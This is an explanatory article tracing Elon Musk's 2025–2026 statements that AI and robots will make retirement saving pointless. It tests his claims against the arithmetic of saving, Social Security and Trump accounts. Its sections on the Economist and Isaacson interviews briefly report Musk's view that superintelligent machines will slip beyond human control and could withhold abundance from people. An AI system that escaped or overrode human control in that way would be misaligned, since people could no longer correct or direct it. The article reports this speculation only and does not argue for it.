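# Elon Musk's claims that AI will make retirement savings unnecessary, December 2025 to November 2026

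## What retirement saving does, and what Musk means by abundance

Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, says that artificial intelligence (AI) and robots will soon produce so much that people will not need to save for old age. He made the claim repeatedly between December 2025 and November 2026, most bluntly on 29 October 2026, when he wrote on X, the social network he owns, that saving for the distant future is pointless.

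Musk expects abundance within 10 to 20 years, Terzo (2026) reported in *Elon Musk, Worth More Than $900 Billion*. If he is right, someone who is 25 today will spend most of their working-age years in an economy of abundance, and someone who is 50 will reach it at about the age when people now retire. Whether either of them can stop saving depends on what they are saving for.

### Why people save for old age

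Retirement saving is money that people set aside while they work, mainly to pay for living costs after they stop. In the 1950s, the economists Franco Modigliani and Richard Brumberg built a theory on this idea, now known as the life-cycle hypothesis. Under the theory, people prefer a steady standard of living to a high one followed by a low one, so they save while they earn and spend the savings afterwards.

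A stripped-down version shows how much saving this takes. Suppose a person works for W years, earning y a year, and then lives for R years on a pension or other income of b a year. Ignore interest, taxes and inflation. Lifetime income is Wy + Rb, and spreading it evenly over W + R years means saving this much in each working year:

saving per year = R ÷ (W + R) × (y − b)

A worker who earns $60,000 a year for 40 years and then spends 20 years in retirement has to save $20,000 a year if there is no pension, and retires with $800,000. With a pension of $25,140 a year, about what Social Security now pays the average retired worker, the worker has to save $11,620 a year and retires with about $465,000. Interest would reduce the required saving further, but Musk's claim depends on the last term, y − b. Saving for this purpose becomes unnecessary when people without work receive as much income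 as they had from working, or when prices fall so far that a smaller income buys the same things.

People also save to insure themselves against risks such as living longer than expected, needing years of nursing care, or losing a job at 58 and not finding another. Because they can't predict these things, they have to save more than they expect to need, which economists call precautionary saving. A forecast of future plenty reduces this kind of saving less than the first kind, because one of the bad outcomes people are insuring against is that the forecast turns out to be wrong.

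Finally, some people save to leave something to their heirs. Universal plenty would weaken this motive too, since the heirs would be well off anyway, though perhaps not the wish to pass on a family house or farm.

### Social Security, workplace accounts and private savings

Social Security, a federal programme that pays a monthly benefit for life, is the base of most people's retirement income in the United States. Workers and their employers each pay in 6.2% of wages, up to a yearly ceiling, and most of that money goes straight out to retirees, survivors and disabled workers. Nearly 72 million people receive benefits, according to the Social Security Administration's *Social Security Announces 3.6 Percent Benefit Increase for 2027* (2026). The law ties the yearly increase to consumer prices, so the benefit roughly keeps its buying power but does not grow with the economy once a person has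 claimed it.

Terzo reported an estimated average Social Security benefit of about $2,095 a month for retired workers in October 2026, or $25,140 a year. The last measured average in Kiplinger's *The Average Monthly Social Security Check* (2026) was $2,087.52, for August. The 3.6% increase for 2027 adds about $75, bringing the estimate to $2,170. Most retirees pay a standard premium of $202.90 a month for Medicare, the federal health insurance for older people. By Terzo's calculation, that leaves about $1,892 of the $2,095 for rent, food, utilities and everything else.

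Workers tend to underestimate how much they will rely on Social Security. According to figures Terzo gives, 36% of workers expect it to be a major source of income, while 66% of retirees call it their primary source.

The Social Security cheque is not fully secure either. The programme's costs have exceeded its income since 2021, according to the Social Security Trustees' *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026), and it covers the difference from reserves. The Social Security and Medicare Trustees, in *A Message to the Public* (2026), expect the retirement fund's reserves to run out in the fourth quarter of 2032, one quarter earlier than they projected a year before. Incoming revenue would then still cover 78% of scheduled benefits, which would reduce today's average monthly payment from $2,095 to about $1,634. For the worker in the example above, a lifelong cut of that size would raise the necessary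 saving from $11,620 a year to about $13,460.

News reports sometimes give a later date, 2034, with 83% of benefits payable. That projection combines the retirement fund with the separate disability fund, which would require Congress to change the law. The trustees attribute the worse long-term outlook mainly to lower assumed birth rates, lower immigration and a 2025 tax law that reduces revenue from taxing benefits. They also say Congress has many ways to close the gap.

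Besides Social Security, many workers have a retirement account through their employer, usually a 401(k). The worker puts part of each paycheck into investment funds, the employer often adds a matching sum, and the government defers the tax until withdrawal or, in some versions, exempts the withdrawals. People can also open an individual retirement account (IRA) on their own, or hold bank deposits, shares and property. A home is a large part of many households' savings. Terzo repeats a remark from an online forum that a retiree with a paid-off house is not really living on Social Security alone.

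These arrangements would fare differently in the future Musk describes. Social Security is funded mostly by a tax on wages, so it would need another source of money if few people earned wages. A 401(k) invested in shares is a claim on company profits, which could rise if machines replaced paid labour. Households with shares would then have a financial cushion during the change that other households lacked.

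### Trump accounts

Musk's first widely reported statement of the claim came in December 2025, in an exchange on X about Trump accounts, a new kind of savings account for children. Congress created the accounts in the tax law of July 2025. The federal government deposits $1,000 once in the account of each US citizen born from 2025 through 2028. Families can also open accounts for older children, who don't get the $1,000, and can add up to $5,000 a year for each child.

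The money goes into low-cost funds that track broad US share indices, such as the S&P 500, according to *Trump Accounts*, a guide on the government's Investor.gov site. The child gains control at 18, when most of the special rules lapse and the account in effect becomes an ordinary IRA. The official publicity mentions education and a first home, but the account is also a very early start on retirement saving.

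The accounts had drawn attention that month because Michael Dell, the founder of the computer company Dell, and Susan Dell had pledged $6.25 billion, enough to give $250 each to 25 million children who are too old for the federal payment. The children must be no older than 10 and live in ZIP codes with a median income below $150,000, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *IRS outlines details for Trump accounts*.

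The Treasury automatically enrolled more than 60 million children in Trump Accounts in the autumn of 2026, but parents still have to claim the accounts, as Tronco (2026) reported in *Nearly 70 million kids now have a Trump Account*. The accounts received about $4.5 billion between July and mid-October. By 1 December the total had passed $9 billion, according to the White House's *Trump Accounts Top $9 Billion* (2026). That is an average of roughly $130 for each of the nearly 70 million children.

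The accounts' future value depends heavily on how much families add. The programme's website, Trump Accounts' *The American Dream Starts Now*, gives an example based on past S&P 500 returns. In it, a child whose family contributes nothing beyond the first $1,000 ends up with $15,000, while a child whose family pays in $5,000 every year has $742,000 at the same age. Musk objected to the scheme because he thought the children would not need the money.

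### Superintelligence, abundance and two kinds of universal income

Superintelligence is AI that outperforms humans at essentially all mental tasks. Musk usually speaks of something more capable, AI that exceeds the intelligence of all humans combined. Even that AI could not produce food or build houses by itself, so robots matter as much as software in his forecast. AI does the mental work, robots do the physical work (eventually including building more robots), and cheap energy powers both.

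Musk uses "abundance" to mean a state in which AI and robots supply more goods and services than people want. In a June 2026 conversation with the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, he predicted that the machines will "run out of things to do for humans" (quoted in Rogelberg, 2026, *Despite his new trillionaire status*).

Abundance in Musk's sense is a much stronger condition than a rich economy, because it compares output with wants, and wants tend to grow. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that technical progress would allow a 15-hour working week by 2030. Productivity did soar, as Royle (2025) notes in *Bad luck, six-figure earners*, but leisure did not follow. Robots also cannot make more of some things, and Royle asks who would get the larger home in the better location if money no longer decided it.

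A universal basic income is a regular cash payment to everyone, with no test of need and no duty to work, usually set near subsistence. Musk instead predicts a "universal high income", by which he means that everyone will receive enough to live very well without working. He was already predicting a high income in place of a basic one when he discussed AI with the British prime minister Rishi Sunak in November 2023. Advocates of a basic income generally have in mind a floor that a government funds through taxes while most things are still scarce, whereas Musk expects people to enjoy a high income once scarcity has mostly gone. He has published no amount, draft law or schedule for it.

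How much people still need to save for retirement depends on the size of the basic income. If the worker earning $60,000 received $1,000 a month from the day of retirement, on top of Social Security, the necessary saving would fall from $11,620 a year to $7,620. This kind of saving would become pointless only if the payment closed the whole gap between retirement income and former earnings, which in this example would take about $2,900 a month on top of Social Security.

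Other people do not always distinguish universal high income from universal basic income. Terzo describes universal high income as covering everyone's basic needs, which would make it a basic income. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, calls for a universal basic income but wants it to let people live well, which is close to what Musk means by universal high income.

### Musk's business interests and earlier remarks

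Musk's companies sell or are developing much of the technology the forecast requires. His AI business makes the chatbot Grok, SpaceX launches satellites and spacecraft, and Tesla is developing a humanoid robot called Optimus. His goal is for Optimus to account for 80% of Tesla's value, although its production has been delayed several times. Investors who believe robots will soon do nearly all work have a reason to pay more for Tesla shares. The forecast may still be true, but Musk's financial interest in it is a reason to look for support from other sources.

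He is also the richest person in the world. SpaceX listed its shares on the stock market on 12 June 2026. According to Rogelberg, they opened at $150, which raised his net worth by about $180 billion in one day, to more than $1.1 trillion. He was the first person to reach a trillion dollars, but Terzo cites a Bloomberg estimate from July of $924 billion. Musk told Diamandis, correctly, that the number "just represents some percentage ownership in companies that I built" and is not cash in a bank. If money did lose its importance, a retiree's bank balance would become useless, but a controlling stake in the companies that make the robots might still give its owner a good deal of power.

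Musk predicted that money would disappear before he made his remarks about retirement. In the 2023 conversation with Sunak, he said that AI would be able to do everything and that work would become something like a hobby. In late November 2025, he said on the Indian podcast *People by WTF*, "I think money disappears as a concept, honestly." He reasoned, in a remark Royle quotes, that money is "a database for labor allocation", a record of who can call on whose work. Once machines meet all human needs without human work, that record has no use. As an example of such a world, he cited the Culture novels of Iain M. Banks, a Scottish writer and self-described socialist. In them, superintelligent machines look after a civilisation whose citizens have no jobs or money, can get virtually anything they ask for, and spend their time as they please. Musk's talk of plenty and optional work clearly echoes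 the books. But the novels depict a society long after its transition, so they are little help to someone deciding what to do with this month's pay.

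## Musk's statements from December 2025 to October 2026, before the post

Musk spoke directly about saving in a reply on X in December 2025 and on a podcast in January 2026. Most of his other statements before the post of 29 October 2026 were general forecasts about money, prices or abundance. They bear on retirement only indirectly, because money could lose its importance long after a person has needed it to pay the rent. The forecasts also vary widely in their dates and conditions.

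| Date | Setting | Claim | When, and on what condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 December 2025 | Reply on X | No poverty, so no need to save | "In the future"; no condition |
| 6 January 2026 | *Moonshots* podcast | Saving for retirement won't matter | 10 or 20 years, if his other predictions hold |
| 22 January | Davos | AI and robots lead to abundance for all | No date |
| 5 February | Interview with Dwarkesh Patel | The US goes bankrupt without AI and robots | No date |
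| March | Abundance Summit | Economy grows tenfold; money stops being relevant | Ten years for the economy, barring a world war; no date for money |
| 17 April | Post on X | Federal cheques are the best answer to AI unemployment | No date; output must outgrow the money supply |
| June | Post on X | Mass and energy replace dollars | Long before AI uses a millionth of the Sun's power |
| 23 July | *The Economist* | Money won't matter | 2036, barring a catastrophe such as nuclear war |
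| 29 September | White House | Abundance and better medical care for all | "Likeliest" result; no date |

### December 2025: a reply to Ray Dalio

In December 2025 Ray Dalio, the founder of the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates, used X to praise Trump accounts. He and Barbara Dalio planned to put $250 into the account of each of some 300,000 children, about $75 million in total, starting in the parts of Connecticut where the median income is below $150,000. Dalio said that savings that compound from an early age would give young people a path to financial independence (Pringle, 2025, *Elon Musk says there will be ‘no poverty’ in the future*).

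Musk replied on 17 December. He called the much larger pledge Michael and Susan Dell had made a few weeks earlier "certainly a nice gesture", but wrote that there would be "no poverty in the future and so no need to save money", and that there would be universal high income instead.

Musk was answering Dalio, although he mentioned only the Dells. He was polite about the gift but rejected the reason for making it. InternetUA's *Маск закликав не накопичувати гроші на старість* (2026) wrongly reports that he supported Dalio's post.

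He gave no date. A child born in 2025 takes control of the money in 2043, so the high income would have to arrive by about then for the accounts to be useless.

The reasoning in the reply also depends on its last step, the high income, because ending poverty alone could still leave the worker in the earlier example living on Social Security, at 42% of former earnings. In an August 2025 post that Pringle quotes, Musk described a high income as the best medical care, food, housing and transport for everyone, "and everything else".

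### January 2026: the *Moonshots* podcast

In an episode of Peter Diamandis's podcast *Moonshots* released on 6 January 2026, Musk turned this into advice. Diamandis and his co-host Dave Blundin had interviewed him for about three hours at Tesla's factory in Austin, Texas. They must have recorded the interview in the second half of December, within about two weeks of the reply to Dalio, because in the transcript (Singju Post, 2026) Diamandis cites a mid-December survey and Musk calls 2026 "next year".

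Diamandis asked how a universal high income would work. Musk said he was "open to ideas" and had not figured it all out. His best guess was that prices would drop as machines produced more. Diamandis then said that if companies stopped paying wages, people would still need money to buy what the companies made, and asked whether the government would tax company profits and hand out the proceeds.

Musk offered a "side recommendation" instead of answering, telling listeners "don't worry about squirreling money away for retirement". He said it would not matter in "like 10 or 20 years". Diamandis added that by then "either we're not going to be here", and Musk completed the sentence by saying that or people won't need to save. Retirement savings would be useless in both of those futures, extinction and plenty. The two men did not discuss the futures in between, where AI makes some people rich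 and leaves others to manage on what they have.

Just after Musk gave this financial advice, Blundin remarked that nobody could predict how all this would unfold. Musk agreed, saying, "It's called singularity for a reason." He meant a point past which technical change becomes too fast to foresee, and his advice was for the period after that point.

Musk made this advice conditional, saying that saving would be irrelevant "if any of the things that we've said are true". He presumably meant if his main predictions come true together, which is a much more demanding condition than a single prediction coming true. Read literally, the statement can't be right, because one of the predictions would by itself require people to save more. Earlier in the podcast, he had agreed that human lifespans would probably increase significantly within ten years. The worker in the earlier example saves $11,620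 a year during 40 years of work to pay for 20 years of retirement, and would have to save $17,430 a year to pay for 40 years of retirement.

Musk expected artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most mental work as well as people can) in 2026. He was "confident" that AI would exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030. He thought AI could already do half or more of white-collar jobs, and that people kept them mainly through inertia. He expected that inertia to last until companies run entirely by AI drove the others out of business. He thought physical work would take longer to automate because it needs robots.

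But he expected the robots to improve very fast, because their usefulness is the product of their software, chips and mechanical dexterity. If each doubles, the robot becomes eight times as useful. When Diamandis mentioned a forecast of 10 billion humanoid robots by 2040, Musk thought the number was low, although he also said manufacturing is very difficult.

Of Musk's predictions, the one about medicine would affect a retiree's budget most directly. He said that within four or five years everyone might have better medical care than anyone has today. He thought Tesla's Optimus robots would surpass the best human surgeons in about three years, or four to be safe, and would probably outnumber them too. Diamandis concluded that people should not go to medical school, and Musk agreed that it was "pointless". Musk had already asked why anyone would be in college now except for the social life.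 His remark about retirement was one of several in which he advised people against investing in a distant future.

All of this assumed what Musk called a "benign scenario", closer to *Star Trek* than to James Cameron's *Terminator* films. Even so, when Diamandis asked how the world could get a universal high income instead of social unrest, Musk replied, "Why not both?" Diamandis said he worried most about the next three to seven years. Musk agreed that the transition would be "bumpy" and predicted unrest and immense prosperity at the same time. Those years fall within the 10 or 20 years, and a household that lost its wages during them would benefit from having savings.

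Musk suggested that the government send people money during the transition, as it had in the COVID-19 pandemic. He thought governments were too slow to do much else about AI. "Nobody's going to starve is what I'm saying," he told the hosts. Earlier in the conversation he had described universal high income as being able to have whatever one wants, which is a far higher standard.

He also said he had been "quite pessimistic" but decided to look on the bright side because, for quality of life, it is "better to be an optimist and wrong than a pessimist and right". That may be sound advice about mood, but being wrong about retirement savings is worse for an optimist, who reaches 70 with none, than for a pessimist, who has money left over.

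### What "10 or 20 years" refers to

News outlets punctuated Musk's January advice differently, which changes its meaning. Singju Post's transcript puts a full stop after "retirement", so savings stop mattering in 10 or 20 years. *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the full stop after "years", so Musk seems to be addressing people who will retire in 10 or 20 years, mostly those in their late forties and fifties. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Predicts Saving for Retirement Would Be Irrelevant in 10-20 Years* also puts it there, but explains the remark as advice not to save over the next several years.

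The transcript's version is the most plausible. Musk had used the same range in November 2025 at the US-Saudi Investment Forum, where he said work would become optional within 10 to 20 years. He thought people would still work for pleasure, as some grow vegetables they could buy in a shop. Diamandis's interjection also fits this version, since he was commenting on what the world would be like by then.

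That still leaves a wide range. Suppose the worker in the earlier example retires in 2029 and draws $23,240 a year from savings, on top of Social Security, to keep the same standard of living. The worker needs seven years of withdrawals, or about $163,000, if savings stop mattering in 2036, and 17 years, or about $395,000, if they stop mattering in 2046. The larger amount is most of the $465,000 the worker would have wanted without any forecast. A 25-year-old will retire well after 2046 and could in principle save nothing under either date. Musk's advice, if correct, is much more useful to the young than to people close to retirement, and he did not distinguish between them.

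Fortune published a version of Quiroz-Gutierrez's article on 12 January and republished it on 26 April, when readers could easily have mistaken Musk's remark for a new statement.

### Davos and the national debt

On 22 January Musk appeared at the World Economic Forum in Davos with Larry Fink, the chief executive of the investment company BlackRock. He called AI and robotics "the path to abundance for all" and said they were the only way to give everyone a very high standard of living, according to *Elon Musk makes the case for why his $2.2 trillion tech empire* (Rogelberg, 2026). He described a world where billions of robots would outnumber people and do work such as looking after children and elderly parents.

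Cheap robot care would remove one of the biggest risks people save against, the cost of years of nursing in old age. Musk does not seem to have made that connection at Davos, and Rogelberg reports no comments from him there about saving. Musk expected working humanoid robots by the end of 2026 and sales to the public within a couple of years. But two days earlier he had warned that production of Optimus would be "agonizingly slow" at first.

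Two weeks after Davos, Musk said in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison, the president of the payments company Stripe, that the United States was certain to go bankrupt without AI and robotics. According to *Elon Musk warns the U.S. is ‘1,000% going to go bankrupt’* (Ma, 2026), his reasoning was that interest on the $38.5 trillion national debt costs about $1 trillion a year, more than the military budget. He had made the same argument on *Moonshots*.

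This warning fits awkwardly with Musk's advice about retirement. If he is right about both, a future in which AI disappoints would also be one in which the government that pays Social Security is broke. People would then need their own savings more than they do now, preferably held in something other than government bonds.

### March 2026: a tenfold economy and an 80% chance of a great future

In March Musk spoke by video to the Abundance Summit, a conference that Diamandis hosts. Diamandis released the conversation on 17 March. According to the transcript in Moonshots' *Elon Musk* (2026), Musk predicted that in ten years the economy would be more than ten times its present size. He called this a "fairly comfortable prediction" if current trends continue and nothing like a third world war gets in the way.

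To grow tenfold in ten years, an economy must grow about 26% a year. At 3% a year, it would take 78 years.

Musk said a great future was "probably 80% likely", perhaps more, and warned against complacency because some of the possible outcomes are bad. He did not say what the other 20% would look like. A 20% chance of something worse than great is still large by the standards of ordinary financial planning, since homeowners buy insurance against fires that are usually much less likely.

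Diamandis asked again how people would get to a universal high income, and Musk gave a shorter answer this time. "We're basically just issuing money to people," he said, and prices would still fall because the output of goods and services would grow faster than the money supply. The robots would need to come first, and he expected Tesla to start making the third version of Optimus very slowly in the summer of 2026 and to reach high volume around the summer of 2027.

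Then Diamandis asked whether money would lose its value. Musk thought it would "stop being relevant at some point in the future", probably in a world like that of Banks's Culture novels. He gave no date for this forecast, which was about money in general, but by his own figures it could be some way off. He said that an economy a thousand times the size of today's would probably satisfy every want people can think of. An economy growing tenfold every ten years, the pace Musk found comfortable, would reach that size in 30 years, or about 2056. That is a decade after the latest date he had given for retirement savings.

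Musk might reply that growth will speed up, or that people will be satisfied well before the economy has grown a thousandfold. Even so, if the economy grew tenfold by 2036, it would be only a hundredth of the size he named. It would be far richer than today's, but people could still want more than they had.

On 11 June, the day before SpaceX listed its shares, Diamandis posted a clip of this conversation on X, and Rogelberg reported it as a recent conversation. The remarks about machines that run out of things to do for humans, and about a fortune that is just a percentage of some companies, appear almost word for word in the March transcript. They therefore date from March and are not a separate prediction.

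### Federal cheques, and energy in place of dollars

Musk made his most concrete policy proposal shortly after midnight on 17 April, when he wrote on X that "Universal HIGH INCOME via checks issued by the Federal government" was the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI. He added that the payments would not cause inflation, because AI and robots would increase the supply of goods and services far more than the cheques would increase the money supply. The post drew more than 32 million views within hours, The Washington Times (2026) reported. Musk pinned it to the top of his account, according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk backs ‘universal high income’ to combat AI job losses*.

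In January Musk had only hoped that the government could "just issue people free money". By April he was recommending it, though he did not say who would qualify.

That omission matters because retirees may not qualify for the cheques. The Washington Times describes them as payments to people who have lost their jobs to AI, whereas "universal" implies that everyone gets one. If only displaced workers were paid, retirees would still live on Social Security and their savings. Those savings would be unnecessary only if the payments included retirees and were as large as Musk has in mind.

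In a June post that Business Today reported, Musk wrote that "conventional money will no longer be relevant" long before AI could use one-millionth of the Sun's power, and that mass and energy would "take the place of dollars". He thought using that much power would produce more than a million times the intelligence of all humanity. It would require making solar panels and radiators on the Moon and launching them into deep space with a mass driver, an electromagnetic catapult.

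"Long before" such a project is a loose deadline. Musk had said on *Moonshots* that humanity was very far from capturing even a billionth of the Sun's energy. But in March he had expected a mass driver on the Moon within ten years, so he may think the whole project is closer than it sounds.

The June post also seems to conflict with the idea that nobody will need to save. If mass and energy replace dollars, they must still be scarce enough to be worth counting, and people who own some will be better off than people who don't. Musk had similarly said on *Moonshots* that the currency of the future would essentially be wattage. In an economy like that, careful people would have a reason to own part of a power station, much as they now own shares. Musk may instead have meant trade among machines, with people getting what they want for free, which would avoid the conflict. At the Abundance Summit,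 he had said that AI would one day "not use human currency" and would care only about power and mass.

### July 2026: a year for the end of money

In an interview with Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of *The Economist*, Musk said that by 2036 "money won't matter". The magazine filmed the 90-minute conversation at Tesla's Texas factory on 20 July and released it on 23 July, according to Basenor's *The Economist's Musk Interview* (2026). Musk reasoned that people want money only for the goods and services it buys, and that machines will produce more of both than anyone can consume. Lichtenberg's *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked* (2026) reported that he expected deflation, a general fall in prices, to be a bigger economic problem than inflation. He made an exception for catastrophes such as a global nuclear war.

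The year 2036 is the near end of the range he had given for retirement savings in January, and it is much more definite than the "some point in the future" of March. His forecast for AI had not moved earlier to match. In January he was confident that AI would exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030, and in July he expected this in about five years, which would be 2031, though the difference may only be rounding. A date of 2031 would leave only about five years to build the robots, factories and power plants needed to provide houses and hospital beds using superintelligence.

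Vinod Khosla added a political condition to the forecast, which Musk had not done. In a reply on X that Lichtenberg quotes, Khosla said money won't matter in 2036 "only if the politics permits this great abundance".

cnyes' *馬斯克:AI浪潮無法阻擋* (2026), a Chinese version of the interview, reports that Musk also expects machines to have replaced human work entirely in ten years, and humans to no longer run the world. He would not press a button to stop AI if one existed, because he believes AI will bring an age of plenty. InternetUA adds that he expects AI to do every job better than a person can, with the possible exception of being human.

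Musk thus expects people to lose control of the world at about the same time as money stops mattering. Whether they shared in the abundance would then depend on the machines, or on whoever still had influence over them. This supports his advice for a grimmer reason, because savings would offer little protection if the machines withheld the abundance. A bank balance has value only while people or institutions can honour it.

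Musk said in the interview that AI can take him from "exhilaration to terror" in a single day, and that his "philosophical conclusion" for now is to look on the bright side. He had told Diamandis the same thing in January. His optimism is a choice and doesn't add to the evidence that things will go well. The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* credits him with mass-producing electric cars and building reusable rockets against the odds, but describes him as intransigent on matters outside his expertise.

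### September 2026: remarks at the White House

On 29 September Musk spoke to reporters outside the West Wing of the White House, beside President Donald Trump, after a lunch for technology leaders. He said the most likely result of AI and humanoid robots was an "age of abundance" in which people receive a universal high income instead of a basic one (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI, or SI, pardon me” will give you better healthcare*). This wording was less certain than his reply to Dalio, in which he said there would be a universal high income.

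He then promised that everyone in the world could have better medical care than anyone present had, "including me". He had said much the same at the Abundance Summit, where he mentioned needing three neck operations because surgeons got the first two wrong.

"Not if they haven't got a job," a reporter called out.

Musk answered that jobs have always changed. He pointed to the clerks who once filled whole buildings calculating interest for banks, a job that computers now do, and said no one would choose to return to it. He had used the same example on *Moonshots* to argue that companies that rely on AI will beat companies that don't.

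The reporter questioned who would get the care. Many Americans have health insurance through an employer, and Stanciuc notes that about 26.7 million people were uninsured for all of 2025. Even an excellent robot surgeon can't help a patient who can't pay for the operation. Musk has argued elsewhere that robot surgery will cost almost nothing and that everyone will have a high income with or without a job, and he could have given either reply here.

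His answer fits a forecast in which people still need retirement savings. When machines replaced the clerks who calculated interest, later generations found other paid work and kept saving for retirement from their wages. If AI changes jobs in the same way, people will still earn a living, stop working at some age and need something to live on afterwards. Saving would become pointless in the way Musk describes only if AI did what earlier machines did not and permanently took over the work while people continued to receive an income.

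## The October 2026 post and the Baron interview

At 2:05 a.m. Eastern time on Thursday, 29 October 2026, Musk wrote on X that "saving money for the distant future is pointless", and gave "the advent of super intelligent abundance" as his reason. The post, which contained nothing else, was his bluntest statement on the subject. Newspapers in several languages reported it within a few days.

### A reply in one sentence

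Musk was replying to another user, according to VnExpress' *Tiết kiệm tiền cho tương lai là vô nghĩa* (2026). The user had written that they weren't too worried about their own questionable financial decisions, because they believed the world would become so prosperous that these would hardly matter. Musk posted his agreement in the middle of the night, and he had not been asked how to plan for retirement.

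He gave no date, condition or explanation. InternetUA wrote on 2 November that he had not explained his position in any detail, and VnExpress reports no follow-up from him.

The word "distant" is the only limit he set. If he still had his January range of 10 or 20 years in mind, the distant future begins between 2036 and 2046, and the post would not apply to money kept for a new boiler, a spell out of work or a retirement in 2029. Some headlines dropped the word. *Elon Musk's bold AI prediction* (Pavithran, 2026) quotes the post correctly, but its headline has Musk calling saving money pointless without mentioning the distant future, so people who read only the headline got much more sweeping advice than Musk had given.

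The missing condition matters more. Nine days earlier, Musk had been the first guest on *The Builders*, a podcast by his biographer Walter Isaacson. He told Isaacson that AI might still threaten humanity's survival and that he had never denied it, according to Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese version of the conversation. He doubted that people could control machines far more intelligent than they are, and thought such machines might treat humans as humans treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, watching from a distance without ruling them.

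Musk probably did not change his mind in nine days. He either had no room to mention the risk in a one-sentence reply or did not think of it. But someone who saw only the post would not know that Musk expects people to lose control of the machines that are supposed to provide for them.

### The reaction

The post drew more than 2.8 million views and 4,000 comments in a day, VnExpress reported. Musk's April post about federal cheques drew more than ten times as many views within hours.

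VnExpress cited two of the critical comments. One user told Musk that he could say this because he had money, and that people without money could not. A former high school teacher asked him to stop, saying children would hear only that they didn't need to work hard.

Musk's advice on education is less one-sided than the teacher feared. In January he called medical school pointless, but in September he told young people to study the arts, sciences and engineering so that they would know what to ask of AI and robots (Fore, 2026, *Elon Musk says money might 'not even matter' in the future*). He has not given people a similar reason to keep saving.

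In Hungary, PCW Plus' *Elon Musk szerint teljesen felesleges félrerakni a pénzünket* likened Musk's attitude to that of technology enthusiasts who happily smoke because they expect AI to soon cure cancer. The comparison is fair in that both the smoker and the non-saver face consequences decades later and count on an invention to prevent them.

### The charge of hypocrisy

Much of the criticism was about Musk himself. In *Elon Musk, Who is Hoarding Nearly a Trillion Dollars*, Landymore (2026) called the post "a feat of hypocrisy" from a man worth more than $900 billion. Landymore wrote that Musk could spend $100 million every day for the next 20 years and still not come close to using up his fortune.

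That is a modest exaggeration. Spending at that rate would total about $730 billion, or 80% of the $916.8 billion at which Forbes valued his fortune, according to VnExpress. He would have about $186 billion left.

Musk could sincerely expect money to become irrelevant by 2036 and still keep his fortune, despite the charge that keeping it shows he doesn't believe this. Most of the fortune is shares in his own companies, and if he sold enough of them to spend it, he would lose the power to decide what SpaceX and Tesla build. Someone who also expected robots and rockets to matter more than ever would keep the shares to retain that power.

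This defence creates a problem for his advice. If the machines are worth owning even then, ordinary savers have a reason to hold shares too. Musk could reply that ordinary savers will never have enough votes for control, and that the dividends they would get are no use to people who can already have anything they want. That reply works if the abundance reaches everyone, but if it mainly reaches the owners, small shareholders would be much better off than people who had followed Musk's advice and owned nothing.

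Musk's record of giving is also harder to defend, because money in a charitable foundation is meant to be given away. Landymore cites a *New York Times* report that the Musk Foundation, which has nearly $15 billion in assets, gave away $421 million less in 2023 than the required minimum. A donor who expects poverty to disappear within 20 years has an unusually good reason to give quickly, because a gift that would do a poor family a lot of good in 2026 would do none in 2046 if Musk is right.

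InternetUA reports that Musk has also promised to give every child in the United States one SpaceX share, and that nobody knows yet whether he will do it. At the June opening price of $150, one share for each of the nearly 70 million children with Trump accounts would cost about $10.5 billion, or a little over 1% of his fortune. The shares would be a long-term investment, which Musk says these children do not need.

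Musk's forecast could be correct even if he is a hypocrite, because his wealth doesn't make abundance any less likely. Nate Soares, a former Google engineer who is now president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, said on a podcast in October that he had put nothing into his retirement account for the past decade, VnExpress reports. His reason is the opposite of Musk's: he thinks it more likely than not that humanity will be gone within ten years. Soares acts on his forecast, but that doesn't make extinction any more likely.

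People's actions are better evidence of how firmly they believe something than their statements. Soares has given up a financial cushion that he will badly need if he is wrong. Musk has not had to give up anything for his forecast, so his conduct doesn't show how much he would risk on it.

### Who pays if the advice is wrong

The critics have a stronger argument about the cost of a mistake. Suppose the worker in the earlier example, who earns $60,000 and saves $11,620 a year over a 40-year career, is halfway through that career in 2026. The worker reads Musk's post, stops saving and waits for 2036. Ignoring interest, the worker has an extra $116,200 to spend over those ten years.

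If abundance has not arrived by then, the worker has ten years left and would have to save $23,240 a year, or 39% of earnings, to make up the difference. A worker who goes back to the old saving rate would retire with about $349,000 instead of $465,000. Retirement income, including Social Security, would then be about $42,600 a year instead of $48,400.

A 12% cut is unpleasant but bearable. Someone who takes the advice at 25 and never saves would retire with only Social Security, and might not realise the mistake until it was too late to do much about it.

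Musk, on the other hand, could lose 99% of his fortune and still have $9 billion. If the forecast failed, he would be embarrassed but not poor. The commenter who told Musk that only people with money can talk like this made much the same point. People with less money have good reason to want stronger evidence than Musk needs before they act on the forecast, though this is not an argument against the forecast itself.

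### An hour with Ron Baron

On Friday 6 November, eight days after the post, Musk spoke for an hour with Ron Baron, chief executive of the investment firm Baron Capital. Baron was hosting his firm's annual conference at the Metropolitan Opera House in Manhattan, and Musk joined by video link (Rogers, 2026, *Elon Musk touts data centers in space at Baron Investment Conference*).

Musk described a more lavish future than before. He said digital superintelligence would meet every human need with capacity to spare and could make someone a castle as a "side project", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Predicts AI and Humanoid Robots Will Eliminate Scarcity* (2026). He again promised everyone better medical care than the best available today, and said everyone would have an extremely high income. *Abundancia sin límites* (2026), from the Russian state outlet RT en Español, translates the phrase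 as an extremely high universal basic income, which conflates two ideas that Musk usually keeps separate.

He also said today's economic system would come to look backward and its money would seem as primitive as paying with seashells, according to IT Home's *马斯克描绘AI时代的“童话”* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider report.

Musk had also promised a castle at Baron's previous conference, on 14 November 2025, according to The Singju Post's transcript, but he had made an exception for people who insist on a particular location. The accounts of the 2026 talk do not mention this exception, which matters a lot to a household saving for a home near its work or family.

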